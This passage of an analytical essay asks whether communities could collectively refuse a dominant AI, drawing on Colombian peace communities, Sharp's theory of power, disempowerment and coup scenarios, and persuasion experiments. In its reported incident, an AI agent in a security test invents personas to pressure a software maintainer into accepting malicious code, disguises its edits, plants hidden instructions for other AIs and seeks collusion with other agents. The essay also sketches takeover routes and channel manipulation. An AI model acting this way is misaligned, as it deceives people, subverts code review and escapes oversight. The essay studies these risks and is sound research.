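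Conditions in Colombia also made some methods easier to use. The guerrillas said they were fighting for peasants, so villagers could hold them to that claim. This would be much harder with a group that had never made any promises. Colombia also had a national network of elected village councils, an active Catholic Church and courts that could at least hear a complaint, even in years when the army was working with paramilitaries.

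Its war was also unusually long. The FARC controlled Librea and Zama for about twelve years, and the Carare association needed many months of talks before the armed groups accepted its terms. The Islamic State held Mosul for only three years, and al-Qaeda held al-Mukalla for about one. Some communities that never organized against an armed group may have had the leaders and the trust to do it but too little time.

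## What a dominant AI would need from people, and for how long

Colombian villagers could bargain with armed groups that needed their help, but hardly at all with paramilitaries who only wanted their land. People facing a dominant AI could be in either position. If it needed their help at first, they could lose most of their bargaining power as machines took over more of the work.

### What the AI would need

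An AI runs on chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and repairs. To control a place, it would also have to know what people there were doing and be able to make them comply. The last column of the table is a rough judgement of how many willing people would be enough.

| Need | Who supplies it now | What machines can already do | Willing people needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical labour | Builders, drivers, factory workers | Repetitive work in places designed for robots | Many |
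| Maintenance | Technicians, electricians, engineers | Detect faults and plan repairs, but rarely do them | Many, often specialists |
| Electricity and sites | Utilities, landowners, local governments | Help run power grids and cooling, but not build them alone | Few to keep, many to build |
| Legal authority | Officials, judges, company directors | Draft contracts and analyse legal documents | A few |
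| Credentials, such as passwords and permission to change software | Employees, software maintainers | Open accounts under invented names | Often one |
| Information | Neighbours, officials, phone and internet companies | Collect and search digital records | Few or none |
| Enforcement | Police and soldiers | Watch people and, increasingly, operate weapons | Many, but falling |

Machines are most capable at digital work. A robot that moves boxes in a warehouse can't drive to a substation after a storm and work out what broke. Chips also wear out, and making new ones takes a long international supply chain with many specialized workers. So an AI with enough robots for daily repairs might still need people several years later to make replacement chips.

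An AI would differ most from an armed group in how it gets information. With access to phone records, payments and cameras, it could learn much of what villagers know about one another without asking anyone. A community could still keep some things off its devices, but only by giving up a lot of ordinary convenience.

An AI would need legal authority only as long as people acted on that authority. For example, a utility's staff will not connect a new data centre without the right permits, but the permits would matter much less to an AI that already controlled the utility.

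### Why a single helper can be enough

Mass refusal works best when the ruler needs many people. Suppose an AI needs one person to hand over a password and asks 100 people, each of whom independently has a 95 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. Even if each person were 99 per cent likely to refuse, the AI would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one helper. Armed groups have the same advantage when they look for informers, since they may need only one. But if the AI needed 50 of the 100 to turn up for work, a refusal rate of 95 per cent would almost certainly stop it.

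Something like the password case happened in July 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In the most serious case in AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real, publicly used software project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. It invented several people and used their accounts to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

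AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions, spread over ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore acted outside the test's limits in nine of its 43 runs, about a fifth. But most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so they were not all independent incidents.

The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task, although agents sometimes behaved this way even with correct instructions. In its technical report, which Willison quotes, AISI says it is uncertain how far the model recognized that it was acting against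 real people. AISI found no resulting harm. This account comes largely from AISI itself, because AISI declined interview requests from Scientific American and was still arranging an outside review when it published.

In this incident, an AI needed a person's permission, tried to get it by deception and failed because the person said no. It is a limited parallel to people refusing a dominant AI, because the agent was trying to finish a test and the maintainer was doing routine code review. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

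The agent also tried to bypass people altogether. It planted hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and follow them, and it left messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. If a maintainer hands code review to an AI assistant, an attacker only has to fool the assistant, and there may be no person involved who could refuse.

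### Sharp's case that every ruler depends on obedience

The American political scientist Gene Sharp spent his career studying nonviolent resistance, and thought that no ruler could escape needing people. Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, argues that rulers have no power of their own. They get it from six sources in the society they govern:

- authority, meaning that people accept their right to rule
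- the number of people who obey and help them
- those people's skills and knowledge
- habits and beliefs that favour obedience
- property, money, transport and other material resources
- the means to punish people.

All six depend on cooperation. In *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, Brian Martin calls this the consent part of the theory. If tax officials stop collecting taxes and railway workers stop running trains, the ruler can do very little, even while still holding the title.

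Rulers can punish people who refuse, but Sharp thinks punishment also depends on cooperation, because the police and soldiers who have to carry it out can refuse too. Punishment also works only if it frightens people into obeying again. The more closely rulers try to control daily life, the more help they need. On this view, an AI that tried to govern every household would be easier to obstruct than one that only kept its own machines running.

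Sharp thinks that for disobedience to work, many people have to refuse at once and keep refusing under repression. They can usually do this only through organizations that act independently of the ruler, such as villages, religious groups and trade unions. Arjona's well-governed villages and the association on the Carare river both fit this description.

Sharp's theory is harder to apply to an AI because he assumes that the help rulers need must come from people. An AI's power would also come from outside it, but the sources could be power stations, chips and robots. Sharp writes that disobedience thwarts rulers in proportion to how many people and institutions take part and how much the rulers depend on them. His account therefore implies that even a unanimous refusal would have no effect on a ruler that didn't depend on them at all.

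### Replacing the people who could refuse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) shares much of Sharp's view of the past but expects the future to be different. It argues that states have served their citizens reasonably well partly because they depended on those citizens. A government that depends on taxes from skilled workers has reason to educate them, and one that needs a motivated army has reason to give its soldiers' families a say. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces.

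AI could weaken each of these ties. If AI systems did most of the work, governments would get most of their revenue from the companies that owned those systems. A government that relies on human security forces can't be too harsh toward the groups its soldiers come from, and individual soldiers and police can refuse orders. Neither restraint applies to an autonomous weapon that works as intended. A state with good enough surveillance might also break up a protest movement before it grew large enough to matter.

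AI could replace people without seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues describe companies and governments replacing people because their competitors are doing it, with each step looking sensible at the time. If there were no longer any workers whose absence mattered, a strike would fail without anyone having to defeat it.

Their closest historical comparison is the rentier state, a country whose government lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on taxes. Such governments tend to be less responsive to their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison to argue that governments should pass one before they lose the incentive to. But it overstates its case by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Many Saudis and Omanis live comfortably, although they have little say in how they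 are governed. A ruler who doesn't need people's taxes may still spend money to keep them content.

Even rentier states need people. Kulveit and colleagues note that these states use their wealth to keep the loyalty of important groups such as elites and the military. Rentier states are therefore good evidence that rulers listen less when they need fewer people, but they don't show what happens when a ruler needs nobody, because no such ruler has existed.

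AI's dependence on people could also reverse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if most people lost their jobs to AI and lived on payments from the state, the state would gain economic leverage over them and they would lose theirs over the state. People who relied on AI systems for their income, food deliveries and medicine would be in a much weaker position to refuse anything than San José's members, who grew their own food.

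*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that a small group of people could use AI to seize a country. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers to follow them and officials to keep working afterwards, so a coup can fail when enough of these people refuse. Replacing them with AI systems loyal to the leaders would remove that check.

The rulers in this scenario are human, but it could lead to a dominant AI. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* on the forum LessWrong argues that people who seized power this way would have to trust their AI systems with it, and could not easily use other people to control those systems. If the systems had aims of their own, the coup would have made it easier for them to take over.

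### How long the dependence might last

Replacing some workers can make those who remain more powerful. If a data centre cuts its staff from 1,000 to 50 and still can't run without them, each of the 50 can do more damage by walking out than any of the 1,000 could before. In a simplified economic model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while machines take over more tasks, then collapse before the machines can do everything. Bargaining power might follow a similar path, so workers could be at their strongest shortly before they lost nearly all their power. A successful strike would then be weak evidence that the next one would work.

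The employer can also manage 50 people more easily than 1,000. It can pay them extremely well, watch them closely and train a few replacements. The 50 may work in the same trade but have no shared village, church or council through which to act together.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, argues that a sufficiently capable AI would need human help only briefly. In his best-known illustration, the AI emails genetic sequences to a commercial laboratory, then pays or persuades somebody who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix the proteins that come back. The proteins form microscopic machines, which build whatever else the AI needs.

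Nobody has built microscopic machines like these, and the AI would have to design them with very little room for trial and error. If the design failed, the AI would still need technicians and power stations, perhaps for decades. Current systems are not good evidence either way, because the argument is about an AI much more capable than any that exists. Even without such machines, the argument points to a weakness in organized refusal, because people can't decide to withhold help from an AI if they don't know they are helping one.

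Ordinary procedures might still stop it. The maintainer in AISI's incident did not need to know who had written the code to turn it down. Similarly, a laboratory that checks every order for dangerous sequences could refuse a dangerous order without knowing who placed it.

If an AI knew that it would need people for, say, ten years, a bargain with it would be risky, because it would have good reason to keep the agreement while it needed their work and possibly none afterwards. Armed groups on the Carare river broke their agreements when coca gave them more to gain by doing so. People would therefore do better to bargain for things that kept the AI dependent on them, such as control of the power supply, than for promises about how it would treat them later.

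### When the people who suffer are not the people the ruler needs

The Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung proposed that oppressed people, who often have little direct influence on their oppressor, could act through intermediaries. He called this the great chain of nonviolence. According to Martin and Varney's *Nonviolence and Communication* (2003), Galtung saw it as a psychological process. When the oppressor feels too distant from the victims to care about them, people closer to the oppressor can bridge the gap. The civilresistance.info bibliography lists his main statement of the idea as a 1989 chapter in a book on Israel and Palestine.

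Gandhi's salt campaign of 1930 worked partly in this way. Protesters walked up to police and did not fight back when beaten with batons. Martin and Varney cite Thomas Weber's research, which found that the police did not soften and, if anything, became more ferocious. But the American journalist Webb Miller's reports of the beatings outraged people in Britain and the United States. Britain's colonial government could ignore Indian protesters more easily than it could ignore British voters.

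A ruler who needs nothing from a village may still need engineers, bankers or foreign customers, and any of these could refuse on the village's behalf. If a dominant AI had no use for a community, the important refusals would come from the people who ran the AI's power stations, repaired its data centres and made its chips. These people might live thousands of kilometres away and be treated well, so the community would have to give them a reason to risk losing that treatment.

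A ruler can break the chain by replacing the people in the middle. In 1953, prisoners went on strike at Vorkuta, a group of Soviet labour camps in the far north. Some of the Russian guards sympathized with them, slipped them supplies and carried leaflets between the camps. The authorities then brought in soldiers who spoke no Russian, and the strike eventually collapsed, although the prisoners won some of their demands. An automated guard would be even harder to win over. It would have no relatives among the prisoners, and the rhetorical traps that worked on some Colombian commanders might not work on it.

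### Communities that refuse data centres

Some communities have already refused part of what AI needs. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for a large data centre called Project Blue, after residents objected to the water and electricity it would use. The developer had wanted the site to be inside the city so that it could use the city's water supply. After the vote, it pursued a version of the project outside the city limits.

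The residents were refusing a company, not an AI. They were mostly worried about water, power bills and what would happen to their area, as they might have been about a factory. The company had to accept the vote because courts and officials would have enforced it. An AI that did not answer to any human authority would not have to accept such a vote, unless it still needed those officials.

The vote shows that ordinary residents can affect two of an AI's needs, sites and electricity, through institutions they already have. But a developer can usually look for another place, as this one did, and refusing new sites does nothing about the data centres already running. To limit what an AI could do, many places would have to refuse, including some that badly wanted the tax revenue, or the people who supplied the existing sites would have to join the refusal.

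### The 200 households again

The invented village of 200 households can also show how much depends on the ruler's needs. Each household lost 10 units a year by obeying an armed group and 100 if the group punished it.

Suppose an AI takes the armed group's place, with the same 40 units to gain from full rule instead of limited rule. Suppose also that the 4 units the ruler loses with each punishment consist of 1.5 for information that resentful neighbours stop giving, 1.5 for work they stop doing willingly, and 1 for damage to the ruler's reputation elsewhere. Cheap monitoring removes the first loss because the AI no longer needs informers, and robots remove the second by doing the work.

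| Situation | AI's gain from full rule | Cost of each punishment | Most households it will punish | Expected loss if all 200 refuse | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the armed group | 40 | 4 | 10 | 5 | Refuse |
| Cheap monitoring | 40 | 2.5 | 16 | 8 | Refuse |
| Cheap monitoring, some labour replaced | 40 | 2 | 20 | 10 | Either |
| Cheap monitoring, all labour replaced | 40 | 1 | 40 | 20 | Obey |
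| The same, but the AI gains little from ruling | 10 | 1 | 10 | 5 | Refuse |

If *G* is what the AI gains from full rule and *c* is what it loses by each punishment, it will punish up to *G*/*c* households. When all 200 refuse, each has an expected loss of *G*/(2*c*). Refusing is worthwhile only if this loss is less than 10, so *c* must be more than a twentieth of *G*. If *G* is 40, refusing stops being worthwhile when *c* falls to 2, even if every household refuses.

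Cheap monitoring alone does not get that far, but it makes refusal more fragile. The village now needs more than 160 households to take part instead of more than 100, so it can survive only 39 desertions instead of 99. Monitoring could also defeat the refusal before everyone had joined. If the AI discovered the plan when only 30 households had agreed to it, and was willing to punish 16, each of the 30 would be more likely than not to be punished. The people of San José were able to plan in a church while soldiers were in the village, which would be much harder if the AI were listening through every phone in the room.

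The last row of the table describes a more hopeful case. An AI that doesn't need the villagers' labour may also gain less from governing them, and then it would have little reason to punish anyone. Refusing would be as safe as it was under the armed group. The village wouldn't get schools or roads by refusing, because the AI would have no reason to offer them in exchange for cooperation it didn't want, but people might be able to go on running their own affairs.

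That holds only if the AI wants nothing else the village has. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could compete with people for land, energy and raw materials. If the village's land were worth 400 units to the AI, and each punishment still used up only 1, the AI would still gain by punishing all 200 households to get the land. Obeying would then mean leaving, as it did for many people around San José in 1997. The paramilitaries there at least had to find men willing to go into the mountains and drive the villagers out.

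## Which social conditions would let communities refuse a dominant AI

A dominant AI might still need help from some people, such as the technicians who repair its data centres and the officials who sign its permits. These people could refuse, but the first to do so would face the same danger as the first family to defy an armed group. Research on civil wars suggests seven conditions that make a shared refusal more likely to begin and last.

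No community has faced a dominant AI. In the table, only the second column is evidence, and the other two are inferences by analogy.

| Condition | Evidence from civil wars | What an AI would change | Could people meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A material reserve | People who grow their own food can hold out longer | It might control payments, power and deliveries | Yes, for months |
| Shared norms and leaders | Norms make it clearer what neighbours will do, and leaders organize them | It could identify leaders early | Norms yes, leaders less surely |
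| Outside witnesses | Some armed groups behave better when outsiders are watching | It could fake evidence, and might not care who was watching | Only in part |
| Links between communities | Toribío could call on guards from across Cauca | It could deal with each place separately | Yes, if people prepare |
| Knowledge of who else is refusing | Refusing is safer when many people join | It might run the channels people use to find out | In groups that meet in person |
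| Discipline against private offers | One informer can undo a village's pledge | It could make everyone a different offer | Only in part |
| Trusted rules and courts | Villages that govern themselves well can limit armed rule | It might govern better than local people do | Where local institutions already work |

### Reserves, norms, witnesses and links

A dominant AI that controlled payments could make bank savings useless, so people would need to store goods they could use without its permission. If the AI needed only a few specialists, their neighbours would have to support only those few. For example, if 1,000 households each put aside one day's food and fuel a month for a year, they could keep the families of 50 striking technicians for 240 days. Whether that was long enough would depend on how long the AI's data centre could run without repairs. As long as people store such goods, supporting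 those who refuse may be the easiest condition to meet.

A norm against serving an AI would have to be as clear as the Adventist rule against killing that kept La India unarmed. People might agree that an AI shouldn't rule them and still disagree about whether a technician who replaces a cooling pump is helping it rule. San José's rules avoid this problem by listing the acts that members give up, such as selling food to fighters. A union or a town could write a similar list in advance.

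Leaders would be harder to protect, because an AI with access to people's messages might find organizers before they acted. It might also compete with leaders for trust. In Colombia, priests and pastors often helped villages decide to refuse cooperation with armed groups. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, which draws on surveys in many countries, distrust of faith and community leaders was 13.3 percentage points higher than distrust of AI chatbots.

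Outside witnesses might restrain even an AI that was accountable to no one, if it depended on foreign chipmakers and cared about their opinion of it. But the chipmakers would have to believe the witnesses. Many people already struggle to tell what information is true, according to *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey by the American polling centre AP-NORC. An AI could release several fake recordings for every genuine recording of an attack. Visitors who came in person and reported to people who knew them would be harder to discredit.

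Links between communities let people help one another when one community is in trouble. Arjona notes that the Indigenous Guard in Cauca also rescued kidnapped people from outside its own communities. An AI might offer one town the jobs that another had turned down, so towns would need to agree beforehand not to undercut each other. They could also make decisions together without a computer network. If groups of 100 people each sent one delegate to a second meeting of 100, and those meetings did the same, three rounds would connect a million people. People could build such links now, before anyone tries to stop them, though the process would be slow and one dishonest delegate could mislead thousands.

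### When the AI runs the channels

A family deciding whether to refuse needs to know how many others will. It also helps if everyone knows that the others know, because a family may hold back if it thinks its neighbours are still unsure. At an assembly in a church hall, people see the raised hands and can see that everyone else has seen them. Private messages, even if they all arrive, don't show each family that the others have received them.

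In the invented village of 200 households, refusing an armed group was worthwhile once more than 100 refused. Suppose that 150 are ready to refuse an AI on the same terms, but the AI runs the messaging service and tells each of them that only 60 are. Each household would then think it safer to obey, and the refusal would fail despite having enough support. If instead only 30 households were ready, the AI could tell them that 150 were, and they might refuse openly and find themselves alone.

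Some of this has already happened on a small scale. The agent in AISI's incident invented several people to put pressure on one software maintainer, so current systems can make a crowd look bigger than it is. A milder version of the problem arises when people ask an AI to collect opinions. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation*, an account of a workshop on AI and democracy, mentions a project that used an AI moderator to interview 81,000 people. Some workshop participants warned that such a moderator has real power over the result, because it decides what to ask, what to remember and how to convey what people said. A town that used one to find out whether residents wanted to refuse an AI would rely on an AI to report opposition to AI. The claim that a dominant AI would use this power to prevent a refusal is an inference, though a fairly natural one.

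People could check the AI's figures by visiting one another. If only 60 of the 200 households were willing, someone who visited 20 at random would find 15 or more willing ones less than once in 10,000 tries. A visitor who found 15 could therefore be almost certain that the figure of 60 was too low. The check fails if frightened neighbours lie to the visitor, or if the visitor gets the list of addresses from the AI.

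People in a village, workplace or congregation could probably learn who else was refusing if they left their phones at home, but people who know one another only online probably could not.

### One conversation at a time

Armed groups also tried to win people over individually, and some communities made rules against it. In Medio Atrato, according to Arjona, the community demanded that FARC fighters not have romantic relationships with local women. A commander has time to win over only a few people, but an AI could talk to everyone at once, learn what each person lacked and offer each of them something different.

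*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive current AI systems are, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. These conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

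The researchers tried to make the human persuaders as strong as possible. They held a tournament with 1,154 entrants to find talented amateurs, and they recruited professional canvassers from a fundraising firm and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
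|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI systems won mainly by writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The AI kept its lead even after the debaters practised against it and studied its answers. But when the researchers made the AI as slow and brief as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

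In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. An AI can therefore change what people do, at least when the action costs them very little.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations.

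Even a short-lived effect could break a refusal, because people may give in on the day they have to refuse. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group. Suppose 180 of the 200 households have agreed to refuse, and a persuader talks to all 180 with the same success. At the human rates, between 119 and 137 would still refuse, which is enough, but at the AI's rate only about 94 would, and the refusal would collapse.

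Real villagers might be much harder to persuade. The participants were discussing policies with strangers, had little at stake and had made no promise to anyone. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that AI may have no such advantage over people the audience already knows and trusts. People outside an experiment can also decline to talk. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion gives people no choice about seeing the message and ignores whether they consider it legitimate. But a dominant AI could try again every week and add a reward each time, and the experiments don't show what effect repeated conversations would have.

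Since the AI lost its lead in persuasion when it had to slow down, a community might require members to bring any offer to a meeting, where someone reads it aloud and others have time to answer. This would also make private rewards public. But even the slowed AI was as persuasive as a coached debater, and a member who wants the reward has good reason to keep it secret. Such a rule could probably prevent many defections, though not enough if the AI needed only one helper.

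### If the AI governs well

Some communities did not want to keep armed rulers out. Arjona writes that armed groups often won great support where they filled a vacuum of authority, and that even their "social cleansing" campaigns against supposed criminals gained them supporters. Armed groups provided or regulated public services in 60 per cent of the rebelocracies in her sample. If an AI settled disputes quickly, cheaply and without taking bribes, people with bad courts might welcome it for similar reasons.

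Many people have little confidence in their governments. The OECD (2026) found that on average 40 per cent of people in the member countries it surveyed trusted their national government, while 43 per cent had little or no trust in it. The United States did not take part, but the Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* reports that 27 per cent of Americans trusted the federal government in a separate survey with the same question.

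Trust in AI looks higher. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) reports that 58 per cent of people trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, compared with 28 per cent for elected officials. The best-known version of the figure, in the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, is that 58 per cent trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. If Project Liberty's description is right, that version is misleading, because the two percentages are separate shares and neither measures how many people trust chatbots *more*. Only about 34 per cent trusted the companies that make AI. A dominant AI would not answer to any company, so distrust of companies might not put people off it.

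Trusting a chatbot's advice is also different from wanting it to govern. In a later survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries, the Collective Intelligence Project found that 36.6 per cent thought AI could make better decisions for them than their representatives. But only 3.7 per cent wanted an AI to make community decisions for them, while 49.7 per cent wanted one that helped them understand the issues and left the decision to them. 65.8 per cent said AI should never set the rules everyone lives under, even if it decided more accurately than humans. Two-thirds of the participants were under 35 and all used the internet, so they don't represent the world's population.

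Other surveys have found more support for AI rule. Rasmussen and the Heartland Institute, a free-market advocacy group, asked likely American voters aged 18 to 39 whether an advanced AI should take control of most public policy decisions "if AI continues to improve". The Washington Times (2025) reported that 41 per cent would support this, though the condition that AI keeps improving probably raised the figure. But Verasight's March 2026 survey, *Views on AI in elections*, found that 63 per cent of American adults were uncomfortable even with letting a chatbot help them choose a candidate.

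It is also unclear whether people who distrust their government turn to AI. In the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), people who trusted their government were more optimistic about its use of AI. This may only mean that people who distrust a government distrust whatever tools it uses. But *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI* (Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in attitudes to AI generally, among 8,806 people in six European countries, so many people who distrust politicians may distrust AI as well.

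People who dislike AI might still accept its rule if they dislike their government even more. Edmund Kelly, a researcher at Oxford, used panel and experimental evidence to show that political distrust makes people more willing to support authoritarian government, although applying this result to AI is an inference. AI may also add to that distrust. Labroots (2026) describes a study in which people who read that AI would replace jobs came to trust political institutions less.

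Local institutions probably matter more for refusal than national ones. Armed groups usually began by settling quarrels, and the OECD found that people trusted courts and local government significantly more than national government. A town with good courts would have something to defend. A whole country would find it harder to refuse, because the losing side would have to accept the decision. Fortune (2026) reports that only 34 per cent of adults in the United States have much trust in the government's certification of election results, down from 40 per cent in 2024.

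People can resist rulers whose services they value, as many did in Mosul. But most of that resistance was individual, and Arjona's theory would predict much the same under a competent AI. To stay able to resist collectively, a community would have to keep settling its own disputes even when the AI offered a quicker answer. That would take effort every week to preserve an ability people might never need.

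### Whether a village is a good model

The best evidence on refusal comes from places where everyone knows everyone, but most people who deal with an AI are scattered across the internet. This seriously weakens any hope that the online public could refuse together. A person gives up far less by leaving a group chat than by leaving San José, and online neighbours may not be real people.

But the people whose help the AI needed most would have workplaces, unions and professional associations. Many of these groups are no bigger than a village, and their members can meet in person and exclude someone who breaks an agreement. Strikes show that such groups can withhold their work. The comparison with villages is weakest on whether they could keep this up for months under threat of violence, for which there is less evidence.

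Well-organized groups can also organize collaboration, as tribal leaders did in Iraq and Afghanistan. A technicians' union might sign one agreement with the AI that commits every member's labour. The union could reduce this danger by requiring every agreement with the AI to be public, expire after a year and pass a vote of all members. The members might still vote to collaborate, and they might have good reasons to if the AI paid and governed well.

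### Whether refusing every side would help the AI

Peace communities refuse to cooperate with the state as well as its enemies. If a human government were fighting a dominant AI, refusing both would hurt the government more, because it would need recruits, taxes and information from ordinary people, while the AI might need only a few specialists. If villages across the country stayed neutral, the AI could easily win as a result.

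This is a strong reason not to copy San José's neutrality. A closer model might be Álvaro Uribe's neutral zones, where civilians would still have helped the army and police. San José's villagers, whom soldiers had attacked, rejected that idea. Whether people should help a government against an AI would likewise depend on how the government treated them.

If officials were taking orders from the AI, helping them would also help the AI, and outsiders might not be able to tell who was in charge. People could reduce this risk by deciding separately on each kind of help. They might repair the government's power lines but refuse to inform on their neighbours, since a list of names would be useful to whoever ended up controlling the government's computers.

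### Experiments that could test the comparison

No experiment can reproduce a dominant AI, but researchers could test individual steps in the argument. The most useful experiment would test whether trusted rules help people refuse an AI's requests as a group. Volunteers in groups of ten could play a game for money in which an AI asks each person to do something that earns them a little but costs the group a lot. The group would keep its money only if at least eight members refused.

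Some groups would first spend an hour settling small disputes under rules they had voted for. Others would spend the hour talking about something else, so that they knew one another just as well. A third set would settle disputes under the same rules without having voted on them, to help distinguish rules that people merely obey from rules they consider legitimate.

Because members influence one another, each group would count as one observation. If 40 per cent of groups held out without rules and 60 per cent held out with them, researchers would need about 95 groups of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With ten people per group, that would take 1,900 people, far fewer than Hackenburg and colleagues recruited.

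Researchers could then vary how members learn what the others are doing. Some groups would see a show of hands, and others would see only a count that the AI reported and could falsify. Researchers could also vary whether the AI made its offers publicly or privately. Trusted rules would be of little use to a dispersed online society if they helped only when members could see one another.

Researchers could also adapt existing studies. In an experiment described by King's College London, workers received tasks from either a human manager or an algorithmic "AI boss". The AI boss affected their job satisfaction and performance but did not change their views on using AI in public policy. In a new version, the AI boss could ask workers to do something they had earlier agreed to refuse. Hackenburg and colleagues' method could be used to test whether people keep a promise to friends when an AI tries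 to persuade them to break it in weekly conversations over several months.

*Ad Machina* describes a survey experiment with about 2,500 Americans on whether people are more willing to hand decisions to an AI when the party they oppose is in power. A similar experiment could vary the quality of local courts and services instead, to test whether people who are well governed are less willing to let an AI take over.

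Real organizations, such as unions or congregations, could also hold drills in which members had to reach one another and agree on a decision without phones or computers. Researchers could randomly choose which organizations prepared beforehand, as the ComunPaz trial did with villages, and compare how long each organization took and how many members it reached.

Refusing would be safe in all these experiments, and researchers could not ethically make it dangerous. They would therefore learn more if trusted rules failed to help people refuse an AI than if the rules succeeded. If the rules did not help when only a few pounds were at stake, researchers would have little reason to expect them to help when the AI could cut off the electricity.
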